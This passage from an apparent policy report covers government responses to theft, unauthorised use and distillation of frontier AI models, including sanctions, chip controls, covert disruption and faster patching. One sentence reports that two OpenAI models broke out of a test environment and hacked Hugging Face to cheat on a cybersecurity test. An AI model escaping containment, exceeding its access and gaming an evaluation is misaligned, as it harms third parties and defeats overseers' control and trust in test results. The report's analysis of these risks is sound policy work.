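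Taking the service offline after a theft of weights would hurt only defenders, though officials may still be tempted to do it because it is one of the few visible steps they can take in a day. Blocking customers does not stop a transfer that is still under way. To stop the transfer, the developer has to disconnect the servers, and it should restore the service from a clean site as soon as it can.

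## Acting against those responsible and limiting their use of the model

Taking a service offline does not affect anyone who already has the weights or has trained a copy. A government can still try to punish those responsible or make the model harder for them to use. By early December 2026 the United States had publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but it does not appear to have penalised any of them for it.

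### The options in rising order of severity

| Measure | American legal basis | How fast | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans | The developer's terms of service | Minutes | The developer's own suspicion |
| Civil suits | Contract and computer-misuse law | Days for an urgent order, years for damages | Enough to persuade a judge |
| Public naming | None needed | Days | Whatever officials are willing to defend in public |
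| Criminal charges | Fraud, hacking and trade-secret law | Months or years | Proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict |
| Entity List designation | Export law | Weeks or months | Specific facts giving reasonable cause for concern |
| Financial sanctions | Emergency economic powers | Days if the file is ready | An official record, often partly secret |
| Limits on chips and rented computing | Export law | A day for a letter to one seller, months for a rule | A risk of misuse |
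| Limits on hosting or using the model | Purchasing rules; probably a new law for private users | Months or years | Evidence about the model |
| Covert disruption | Presidential approval | Months, unless spies already have a way in | High confidence about who owns the machines and where they are |

Officials can do much of this work before a loss. Sanctions lawyers, for example, could keep an up-to-date file on each known reseller network, so that a minister could act within days.

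### Bans, lawsuits and public accusations

Distillers lose little money when an account is closed. CNAS found that CloseAI, a large reseller of access to American models, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses. If each replacement account costs $20 (an invented figure), replacing all 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure would cost $480,000, about as much as the data itself. Doubling the cost of a campaign is worthwhile, but it won't stop a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

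A civil suit can do more, because a judge can order American hosting companies to cut off a reseller even if the defendants never appear. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen logins for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers had used the service to make non-consensual deepfake images. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. CNAS warns that operators like these can start again under a new company name.

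The US government responded to distillation in 2026 mainly by publicly naming those it accused. In April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft" (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). He said officials were finding watermarks of American models on many Chinese ones. The accusation against Moonshot over Anthropic's Fable model came the next day.

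Naming Moonshot does not seem to have deterred it. Anthropic named the company in February, and if the American agencies are right, Moonshot later collected answers from Fable 5, which came out in June. Naming can still be useful because cloud companies can check their customers for links to a named reseller and allied police can investigate it.

### Whether distillation is theft

Stolen weights are trade secrets, and breaking into a computer to copy them is a crime. The law on distillation is much less clear, because distillers usually pay for the answers they collect, even if only through a reseller.

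Breach of contract is the simplest claim, because developers' terms commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models. But the usual remedy is damages. To get them, the developer would have to identify whoever accepted the terms, possibly a reseller using a false name, and then collect the money from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

A trade-secret claim requires both a secret and improper means of obtaining it. An answer that any customer can buy is hardly secret, although a model's hidden reasoning might be. American law permits *reverse engineering*, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. But misrepresentation counts as improper, so a developer's best argument would be that false accounts were used to get the answers.

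The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal hacking law, prohibits entering a computer without authorisation or going beyond what the authorisation covers. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may violate the Act and may also be wire fraud. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. A customer who opens an account honestly and then trains another model on the answers they receive has probably breached a contract without committing a crime.

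Copyright is the weakest basis for legal action. American copyright protects human authorship, so text written entirely by a model generally has no protection. Developers also often assign customers whatever rights exist in the answers. Relying on copyright would also draw attention to developers' own training on other people's work. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) describes ownership of the data in AI systems as a fraught question.

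Fedasiuk would punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. A ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because every AI developer distils models and anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. It would also protect two or three leading developers and disadvantage everyone else. Fedasiuk's rule is sensible, but it would miss a company that buys a reseller's logs instead of opening false accounts itself. Penalties would need to cover anyone who knowingly buys data collected by fraud.

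Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over distillation. Charges have little effect on people in China, who can avoid trial by staying there. Charges matter more for insiders, such as the former Google employee charged in 2024, and for resellers in countries that cooperate with American police. CNAS found that resellers' servers were concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, and it recommends formal requests for legal help targeting specific operators.

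### What H.R. 8283 would do

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, or H.R. 8283, would set up a procedure for moving from accusations to penalties. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. According to IAPS, an amendment moved the State Department's duties to Commerce. The text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), has this timetable:

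- Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, officials determine which foreign companies have carried out "model extraction attacks" on American closed models, and which sell the accounts that make the attacks possible.
- Within 210 days, they report to Congress and publish advice on detecting, preventing and responding to such attacks.
- By the same date, a committee of several agencies votes on whether to add companies to the Entity List.

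Officials would also keep a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those that had carried out attacks in the past year. The president could choose to freeze the property of any company that officials identified.

Officials rarely see a rival's training data, so the bill would let them infer a campaign's purpose from the volume and timing of requests, the skills targeted, coordination between accounts, and whether the activity matches the rival's development schedule. Anthropic used roughly the same evidence in February.

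The bill's definition covers querying a model, so it probably would not cover a thief who copied the weights, or intruders like the April group, who used a restricted model without training another. The Entity List vote appears to cover only attacks that happen after the assessment is finished. Moonshot's alleged copying of Fable 5 could lead to financial sanctions under the bill but not to that vote, although Commerce could still list the company under its existing powers.

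The 180-day assessment is too slow for an emergency. IAPS cites a British government estimate that frontier models' capabilities double every four months, which implies that they would nearly triple in that time. The assessment is better suited to building a case against companies that distil American models year after year.

The operation would also be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the information-sharing and reporting would take the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. The office expects very few additional people and organisations to face penalties.

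**Ordinary research.** Critics object that the bill's definition of an attack depends too heavily on developers' terms of service. Under the bill as introduced, breaching terms that forbid training another model counts as an attack, even without false accounts or a large volume of requests. Any foreign person who carries out such an attack, wherever they are, is an "entity of concern". A university team in Paris that trained a small open-weight model on a few thousand of Claude's answers could qualify. Officials would be unlikely to impose sanctions on the team, but the university's lawyers might still advise against the project.

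*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on concerns about a US bill against AI model theft, points out that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often, so an American developer could widen the scope of federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. The report describes proposals to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to protect open-source development and safety research explicitly. It also suggests publishing a summary of the evidence against each company on the public list, because officials might otherwise rely on developers' unverified claims.

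These changes would cost the government little. The campaigns that worry officials involved thousands of false accounts and would meet the stricter definition easily.

Just Security defends leaving sanctions to the president's judgement, because a president can offer to withhold them if a company stops distilling and makes commitments that officials can verify. An automatic penalty would remove that bargaining power. But the threat has to be believable, and it becomes less believable with each month that passes without action after Bessent's warning.

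H.R. 8283 has not become law. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists three other export-control measures in the House version but does not mention H.R. 8283. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

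A milder bill would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on countering distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It would be less contentious but would not punish anyone.

### Entity List designation and financial sanctions

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and the department usually refuses to grant one. Being listed limits a company's access to American chips, software and equipment, but may not stop it from using an American model. CNAS explains that BIS, the bureau that manages the list, does not normally treat cloud computing or a model's answers as items it can control. In June, however, Commerce treated access to Fable 5 as an export, so it would have to decide which position it holds before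 relying on the list to cut off a company that distils American models.

The best test so far is Z.ai, which the Commerce Department added to the Entity List in January 2025 over military AI research. American agencies say the company distilled American models anyway, and it later released GLM-5.3. It might have progressed faster without the listing, but planners should not expect listing a company to stop distillation or the development of a dangerous model.

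None of the other five companies seems to have joined Z.ai on the list because of distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reported in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer for that reason.

Financial sanctions can restrict more than the Entity List does. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat can freeze property and prohibit transactions. CNAS proposes a new order with two levels of penalty. The lighter one would bar American companies from selling computing or model access to a named developer, which would close the gap in the Entity List. The heavier one would cover the developer and any company it owns at least half of, freezing their assets under American control and cutting them off from American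 business.

CNAS would start by using the heavier penalty on resellers. It would use the lighter one on Chinese developers and move to full sanctions if the developers continued. Starting with resellers makes sense because they supply several developers at once and depend on payment services. But a rule against selling to a developer will not deter one that already buys access under false names. The rule would mainly make American companies check their customers' identities more carefully.

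Full sanctions would also hurt American companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had never paid a Chinese model developer. Sanctions would therefore not reduce the developers' income in these cases, but might leave American users unsure whether they could legally keep using the models they had downloaded.

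Just Security recommends exemptions and time to wind down existing arrangements. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system but could drop most of the others almost immediately, which suggests how long the wind-down period should be.

### Why chips are the favourite lever, and where it fails

Running or training a large model requires advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. Unlike a copied file, chips are physical objects that have to cross borders and that officials can count. Governments can also restrict chips without proving what happened in a particular theft.

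Limiting access to chips is least effective against a thief who only wants to run a stolen model. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and each chip has 140 gigabytes of memory, about 20 chips would hold one working copy with room to spare. They would cost $800,000 to buy at an assumed $40,000 each, or $1,440 a day to rent at an assumed $3 an hour each. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At $40,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips, enough for 12,500 copies.

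A shortage of chips is a bigger obstacle to training a rival model, though not at the distillation stage itself. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. A student model that uses 50 billion weights to process each token would need about 10^22 operations to learn from 32 billion tokens, the estimate for the February campaigns. A thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would finish in under seven hours. Building the base model beforehand and reinforcement learning afterwards take the most computing, so a shortage of chips slows those stages most.

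Smuggling is the best-known way around the controls. According to IAPS, DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model in China on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. The Chip Security Act, one of the three measures in the House defence bill, is meant to make smuggling harder by requiring location verification for exported chips. The requirement would not affect chips already in China.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on this kind of remote access. Any such rule depends on cloud companies knowing who is actually renting, and distillers have already hidden behind resellers. Cloud companies outside American jurisdiction may also have little reason to check who their customers are.

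Chinese manufacturers also make AI chips. CNAS considers China's shortage of computing power large and growing, which suggests that domestic production has not made up for the controls. But the Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes the Chinese government as wanting to control every layer of AI technology. Less advanced chips can also run a stolen model, though more slowly and with more electricity. The MATCH Act, also in the defence bill, addresses domestic production by restricting the machines used to make chips.

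The third measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress more say over sales of advanced chips to China. AIAIAI.FYI, citing Bloomberg, reported on 8 December that Congress was on track to pass all three measures within days. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic had called for tighter controls in July, arguing that Chinese rivals were using distillation to close the gap. Anthropic would benefit commercially from slower rivals, but its argument about training is sound.

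These laws are long-term policy and would do little in the week after a theft. During that week, the Commerce Department could send an "is informed" letter to block a pending chip sale to the suspected thief, and ask cloud companies to look for the stolen model on their machines. Both steps would work best against criminals and small states, which have few chips of their own.

### What remains possible once the weights are public

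American export rules generally do not cover published technology. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and the machines that make them are the obvious chokepoints. The Commerce Department can still limit how many copies of a model a listed company runs and how quickly it builds the next version.

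A government could also require cloud services to drop a dangerous model, or to add filters and check who uses it for security work. Many customers use open-weight models through these services because they lack the hardware to run them. Casual criminals would lose the easiest way to use the model, but a state or a well-funded gang could still run it privately. An order to remove every hosted copy would be easy to justify for stolen American weights. It would be harder to justify for GLM-5.3, because the model's own developer released it and defenders also use open-weight models.

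The November report by the House Homeland Security and Select Committees focuses on the users of Chinese models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), it makes 12 recommendations, which include building an American open-weight alternative, testing Chinese models systematically, and keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee devotes one group of recommendations to penalising illicit extraction.

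The chairmen mainly fear dependence on Chinese models, which they compare to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. Their proposals could limit that dependence but would do very little to stop attackers, who can download GLM-5.3 without a federal contract. A ban should also exempt defensive testing, so that a power company can find out what an attacker could do with the same model.

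Any limit on use also requires knowing which model a product uses. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it. The committees therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models behind a product and where they came from. Honest suppliers would probably comply, which is enough for government purchasing but not for catching someone hiding a stolen model.

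### Covert disruption

A government could secretly try to delete a stolen copy, damage the machines that run it or interfere with the thief's work. In the United States, a covert action requires a written finding by the president and notice to Congress's intelligence committees. Military cyber operations have their own approval process.

Supporters of sabotage can reasonably argue that it might take the model away from the thief, whereas sanctions punish the thief but leave the model running. Even a temporary disruption would give defenders time to repair their systems. Secrecy also spares the other government a public humiliation that it might feel obliged to avenge. In 2020, US Cyber Command reportedly disrupted TrickBot, a criminal network of hacked computers, though its operators recovered.

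Surviving copies are the biggest practical problem. If an operation has a 90% chance of destroying each copy, and the thief keeps five copies in separate places, the chance of destroying all five is about 59%, and with ten copies it falls to about 35%. The 90% is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that the government knows about every copy, which it rarely will. A thief who discovers the operation will make more copies and look for the leak that gave the location away, so the government could also lose its best source if the attempt fails.

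Attacking the wrong target is worse than sanctioning the wrong one because, unlike a sanction, a government cannot reverse destruction. In the hypothetical investigation described earlier, three independent signs raised the probability that a theft had happened to 89%. Officials acting on that evidence would be wrong about the theft itself about one time in nine, and they could also misidentify the thief.

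Disabling a stolen copy also risks escalation. The copy might share a data centre with banks or hospitals, or be on a military network whose owner would treat any intrusion as preparation for war. A state that loses one copy could use another to plan a retaliatory attack on the developer's data centres.

Covert disruption makes sense only in a few cases, such as when a criminal group has one known copy and has not yet shared it. Even then, police in the country that hosts the machines may be able to seize them openly. Covert disruption is pointless once anyone can download the weights. A plan should require a separate decision by the head of government, with written answers on how many copies exist, who else uses the machines and how the owner might respond.

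### Chinese countermeasures and the trade talks

Penalties on Chinese companies can disrupt much larger negotiations. In April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that President Trump might want to avoid friction with Xi Jinping before a state visit planned for mid-May (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*). IAPS expected chip controls to be on the agenda for the same trip. After Bessent's threat in July, China issued its own warning, which the state-run China Daily covered in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

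China has ways to retaliate. In late 2025 the United States extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China then tightened its controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. H.R. 8283 has a similar half-ownership provision, and using that provision could provoke the same response. China has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced AI models, according to the House joint report. Such restrictions would hurt American companies that depend on those models, but could also slow the spread of hacking capabilities.

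A president may reasonably decide that a trade agreement matters more than punishing one distiller. That decision should not delay measures that do not target China, such as cutting off stolen accounts or warning software makers. Before an incident, officials should sort the options into those that an agency can use on its own authority and those that need the president's approval because they affect trade. Action against a reseller in Singapore could belong in the first group, while sanctions on Alibaba would clearly belong in the second.

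## Protecting systems once the capability has spread

Repairing exposed systems is the only part of the plan that works the same way after all three losses. A flaw in a hospital's software is equally dangerous whether the attacker found it with stolen weights, unauthorised access to a restricted model or a distilled copy, and the hospital can fix it without knowing which was used or who the attacker is. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had begun containing the intrusion before it learned that OpenAI was responsible, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

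Repairs also need no proof that would satisfy a court, so officials can start them on the first day.

### How much time a head start buys

The length of defenders' head start limits how many systems they can repair before attackers get the capability. The House Homeland Security Committee puts that head start at five months for Mythos Preview, measured up to the September finding that Zhipu's open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

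Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining exposed systems every 60 days. The share still exposed after t days is then 0.5^(t/60), or about 18% after 150 days. If a thief had stolen the weights and started using them after 30 days, about 71% of the systems would still have been exposed.

| Time to repair half of what remains | Exposed after 30 days | After 90 days | After 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
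| 60 days | 71% | 35% | 18% |
| 30 days | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 12 days | 18% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

To get as much done in 30 days as they would otherwise do in 150, defenders would have to work five times as fast.

Sixty days is a realistic average for fixing critical flaws. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. Repairs then slowed, and about 8% of the flaws were still open after a year. If organisations had kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, only 1% would have been left. Many of the flaws still open after a year are probably in equipment that is hard to update, so a plan based on the average will be too optimistic about hospitals and factories.

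The formula also assumes that a fix exists from the start, but someone has to find each flaw, report it and write the fix before users can install it. If that takes 60 days, a 150-day head start leaves 90 days for installation, and 35% of systems are still exposed at the end. With a 30-day head start, every system would still be exposed at the end because no fix would be ready. Officials might not learn of the theft within 30 days, so as much of this work as possible should happen before anyone knows of a theft.

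### Letting defenders use the model first

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the company had found were still unfixed. Software makers had had little time to respond, but the figure suggests that fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. The best measure of Glasswing's results would be how many systems have since received the fixes, but there seems to be no public figure for that.

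CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* finds that AI can speed up monitoring and some kinds of repair, though the strongest results still come from pilots and controlled settings. Rosen and Covino argue that early access gives defenders an advantage only if agencies share information fast enough for others to patch in time. A government that helps choose who gets early access could ask those participants to record how long it takes to develop a fix after discovering each flaw, and how long it then takes to install it.

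Makers of widely used software should get access first because their fixes reach customers everywhere. A British hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, even if nobody at the hospital has used the model. But Microsoft will not test a booking system that the hospital commissioned. For software like that, defenders in a country outside the programme have no head start, because they get a comparable model only when one becomes public, which is also when attackers get it.

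Allies have reason to doubt that they will be included. The June order cut off foreign partners overnight, and in August a group of US senators asked the administration how it would avoid driving allies towards Chinese models, Spencer Fane reports. For an ally with no alternative, running GLM-5.3 on its own machines would be a reasonable way to look for flaws. Unlike an American service, it cannot be switched off by a foreign government.

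Governments also need early access to AI models to test their own networks. CSIS cites reports that Mythos proved capable of breaching the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. Rosen and Covino propose a joint CISA and NSA pilot in which AI systems would search federal networks for weaknesses.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 defenders had to rush out fixes for two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The pair, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at Calif, a security company, used AI to build working exploits.

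Calif alerted the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language. Over the following months, the largest web hosts received fixes before the public release on 21 October. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that word still leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these restrictions were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

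Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes were released. Amazon was among those that detected early attacks. Mass break-ins did not follow at once, though many people had expected them. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers but had not spread widely.

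Accounts of the damage differ. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, published on 4 November, described the exploit in the headline as ravaging servers. A month later, Irei asked whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of a disaster cannot settle that question, because successful and unnecessary precautions look much the same afterwards. Whittaker credits the early distribution of fixes and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Millions of websites and servers were still unpatched at the end of October.

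It is well established that AI helped researchers turn old bugs into working attacks. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI also said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That claim is harder to confirm because people had known about the bugs for two years, and it is unclear whether the early attackers stole the details or found the flaws independently, or whether they used AI.

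The most useful lesson for planners is that defenders with early access should first go back through old bugs that maintainers had dismissed. Software makers often leave a bug unfixed if nobody can exploit it, but that judgement goes out of date when exploits become easier to build. Mythos Preview can combine partial exploits into complete attacks, so a thief who had it could make heavy use of these bugs.

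Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. Some attackers also get a working exploit, as on 29 April, when a researcher published one for a Linux flaw on the day the flaw became public. The next day the security company CrowdStrike (2026) detected widespread use of the exploit, although about 94% of the activity in the first 24 hours looked like testing. Two China-linked groups launched deliberate attacks within 24 hours after a different flaw was disclosed. At the assumed 60-day rate, defenders would repair only about 1% of exposed systems in a day.

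Giving large hosts the fix in advance avoids much of this problem. If they run 60% of the affected sites (an invented figure) and update before the announcement, only 40% are exposed when attackers start work. Ordinary patching would take about 79 days to reach 60%. However, each additional company told about the flaw could leak it. The headline of *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the disclosure as having "stumbled across the finish line". The public fix should be ready before private distribution begins, so that the maintainers can release it within hours of a leak.

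### The clearinghouse and overloaded maintainers

Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, led by the Treasury. It is meant to encourage AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to cooperate voluntarily, and to coordinate finding, checking and fixing software flaws. CISA and CAISI also help coordinate it, according to CSIS.

The clearinghouse could be most useful for removing duplicates. Companies that run similar models on the same code will report many of the same flaws. In an invented example, if five companies each submit 200 reports drawn from the same 300 flaws, the clearinghouse can reduce the 1,000 reports to 300. It can then rank the flaws by how easily an attacker could exploit them and how many important systems run the affected software.

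Maintainers of free software badly need this sorting. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same, and cites a Reuters article in which its director said it had one full-time staff member. If a project receives 30 reports a week and can deal with 10, about 430 will be waiting after 150 days. If they are handled in order of arrival, the newest will wait another 43 weeks, and a serious flaw could go unfixed for the whole head start.

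A clearinghouse should send maintainers checked reports, each with a proposed fix and a test, and pay for someone to review them. Just passing on reports faster would lengthen the maintainers' queue. AI can write many of the fixes, but experts cited by CSIS warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities over 10% of the time. At that rate, 300 hurried fixes could introduce 30 new flaws, so human review will remain a bottleneck. CSIS wants government and technology companies to fund open-source projects, perhaps through a non-profit that pools expertise while leaving the projects independent.

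A theft would expose two weaknesses in the clearinghouse. It depends on voluntary cooperation, so a software maker can ignore a report. It would also hold a list of unfixed flaws that any attacker would want, so it should keep the details of each flaw only until it is fixed.

CSIS argues against holding on to zero-day exploits for intelligence work, as the national security community has occasionally done, now that AI finds flaws so quickly. The argument is even stronger after a model is stolen, because the thief may find a flaw that the government has kept secret and use it against that government.

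### Old weaknesses in South Korea's banks

On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could soon overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026). Their statement was a forecast and did not name any AI company. They urged boards to make sure their defences would work during a real incident.

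About three months later, South Korean financial companies began to discover break-ins. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms, including four banks, and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The regulators had found no evidence that the attackers obtained account or card numbers.

Bank customers may have reacted to the breaches. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reported that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion won. The breaches may not explain the whole drop, but a contingency plan should include the financial regulators who would have to reassure depositors.

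CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence of AI's role, because the company identified computers linked to the campaign and recovered records of the attacker's AI sessions. The attacker ran ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automatically searches systems for weaknesses, mainly on a DeepSeek model. Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions.

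Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, was asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, and replied, "All of it" (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes the breaches as the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. However, regulators had not established whether the same attacker was behind all 16 cases, so AI may not have been used in every one. The attacker's identity was also unconfirmed.

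The attackers used GLM-5.3, but its skill at building exploits may not be why they succeeded. The attacks included SQL injection, a decades-old method that abuses the way a website passes requests to its database. Several break-ins came through supporting systems for employees or loan brokers, which had weaker protection than the banks' core systems. Meyers said that AI made the attacks possible but that poor basic security let them succeed. The Five Eyes were right that AI-assisted attacks would come within months, but these cases provide little evidence of how well strong defences would hold up.

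Regulators inspected 555 financial companies and found deficiencies at 130 (23.4%), including missing security patches, poor oversight of unsupported systems and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. These findings describe conditions only in October, so they cannot replace the 60-day repair rate in the head-start calculation. They suggest that many companies would gain little from early access to a restricted model until they had installed the fixes they already had, which a regulator can require before a loss occurs.

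### Patching orders and isolation

A government can act fastest on its own computers. In the United States, CISA can order civilian agencies to install a fix or disconnect a product. In January 2024, it gave them about 48 hours to disconnect remote-access products made by Ivanti.

These orders do not bind private hospitals or power companies. CSIS calls the American rules for 16 critical infrastructure sectors a patchwork, and wants Congress to require companies to find and fix flaws, or at least give them strong incentives to. It also suggests basic security requirements for all software the federal government buys. Suppliers would have six months to meet them. That is too slow for an emergency, but it would leave fewer flaws to fix when one came.

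An order to patch everything immediately can cause widespread outages if a patch is faulty. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Operators should install an urgent fix on a few machines first, even if they can watch those machines for only an hour or two. Officials can save time by setting patching deadlines in advance, with the shortest for systems that anyone can reach from the internet.

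Operators of some equipment cannot meet any deadline for installing fixes. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, or an update may require shutting down a plant. If a water plant stops for maintenance once a year, the chance that a stop falls within a 150-day head start is about 41%, compared with 8% for a 30-day head start. Writing fixes faster would make little difference for such equipment.

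The operator can instead isolate the equipment by disconnecting it from the internet, removing remote access and letting data flow out but not in. This costs money because staff must do on site what they used to do remotely. An engineer can also still bring malicious software in on a laptop. The plan should list which systems can run in isolation and for how long, so that operators do not have to work it out during an attack.

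Isolation can also keep out tools that defenders need. South Korea's network separation rules for financial companies limit their use of outside services. Lee reports that the authorities have been discussing since June whether to relax the rules so that banks can use external AI to find flaws faster. Relaxing them widely would also give attackers more ways in. A bank could instead build a copy of a system outside the protected network and test the copy, or run an open-weight model inside the network.

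### Help for hospitals, utilities and small companies

Small operators usually repair their systems last because they lack money, urgency and technical staff. Moving to a cloud service helps, since the provider can patch systems for thousands of customers at once. But CSIS notes that the connection to the cloud can still be a weak point, and equipment such as a water company's pumps has to stay on site. Upgrading old industrial controls will be expensive, and many will need a custom solution. Rosen and Covino want the Energy Department's laboratories to work with developers and operators on AI systems that find and fix flaws in this kind of equipment.

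The proposed National AI Reserve Corps, a group of vetted experts, could supply extra people in a crisis. Its members would join as temporary government employees, and contracts with companies could provide more staff. AI experts would be good at judging what a stolen model can do, but a hospital under attack is more likely to need someone who can install updates and restore backups, so the reserve should include both kinds of expert.

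Even a large reserve could not visit everyone in time. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals. If each needed five days of one person's work, 500 people would take 60 working days, or 12 weeks. That might just fit into a five-month head start, but most hospitals would still be waiting after 30 days. It would be quicker to send most of the reserve to the companies whose software the hospitals share. If 20 suppliers covered most hospitals, each could have 20 extra people from the first day. The other 100 could go to hospitals running software that nobody else will fix.

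## Rehearsing the plan and judging whether it works

No government seems to have published a detailed account of an exercise about stolen model weights. Officials have rehearsed several similar emergencies, though, and two problems recur. Players argue about how serious the event is, and many of their choices depend on knowing who was responsible.

### What a tabletop exercise can test

In a *tabletop exercise*, players receive news of an invented emergency in stages and decide what they would do, without touching any real system. A facilitator leads the discussion, and note-takers record what the players wanted to know or do but couldn't.

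RAND has run hundreds of these simulations about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people, often playing the US president's senior security advisers, spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. The crisis usually gets worse halfway through the session. Participants need no preparation.

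An exercise like this can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to warn hospitals, or that nobody knows who can sign an order overnight. It cannot show how likely a theft is or whether a defence would work. Testing a defence requires technical work, such as the test reported in the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, which found flaws that discussion alone could have missed.

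A *drill* falls between the two. Staff make the real phone calls and close a real test account while someone times them.

### What earlier exercises found

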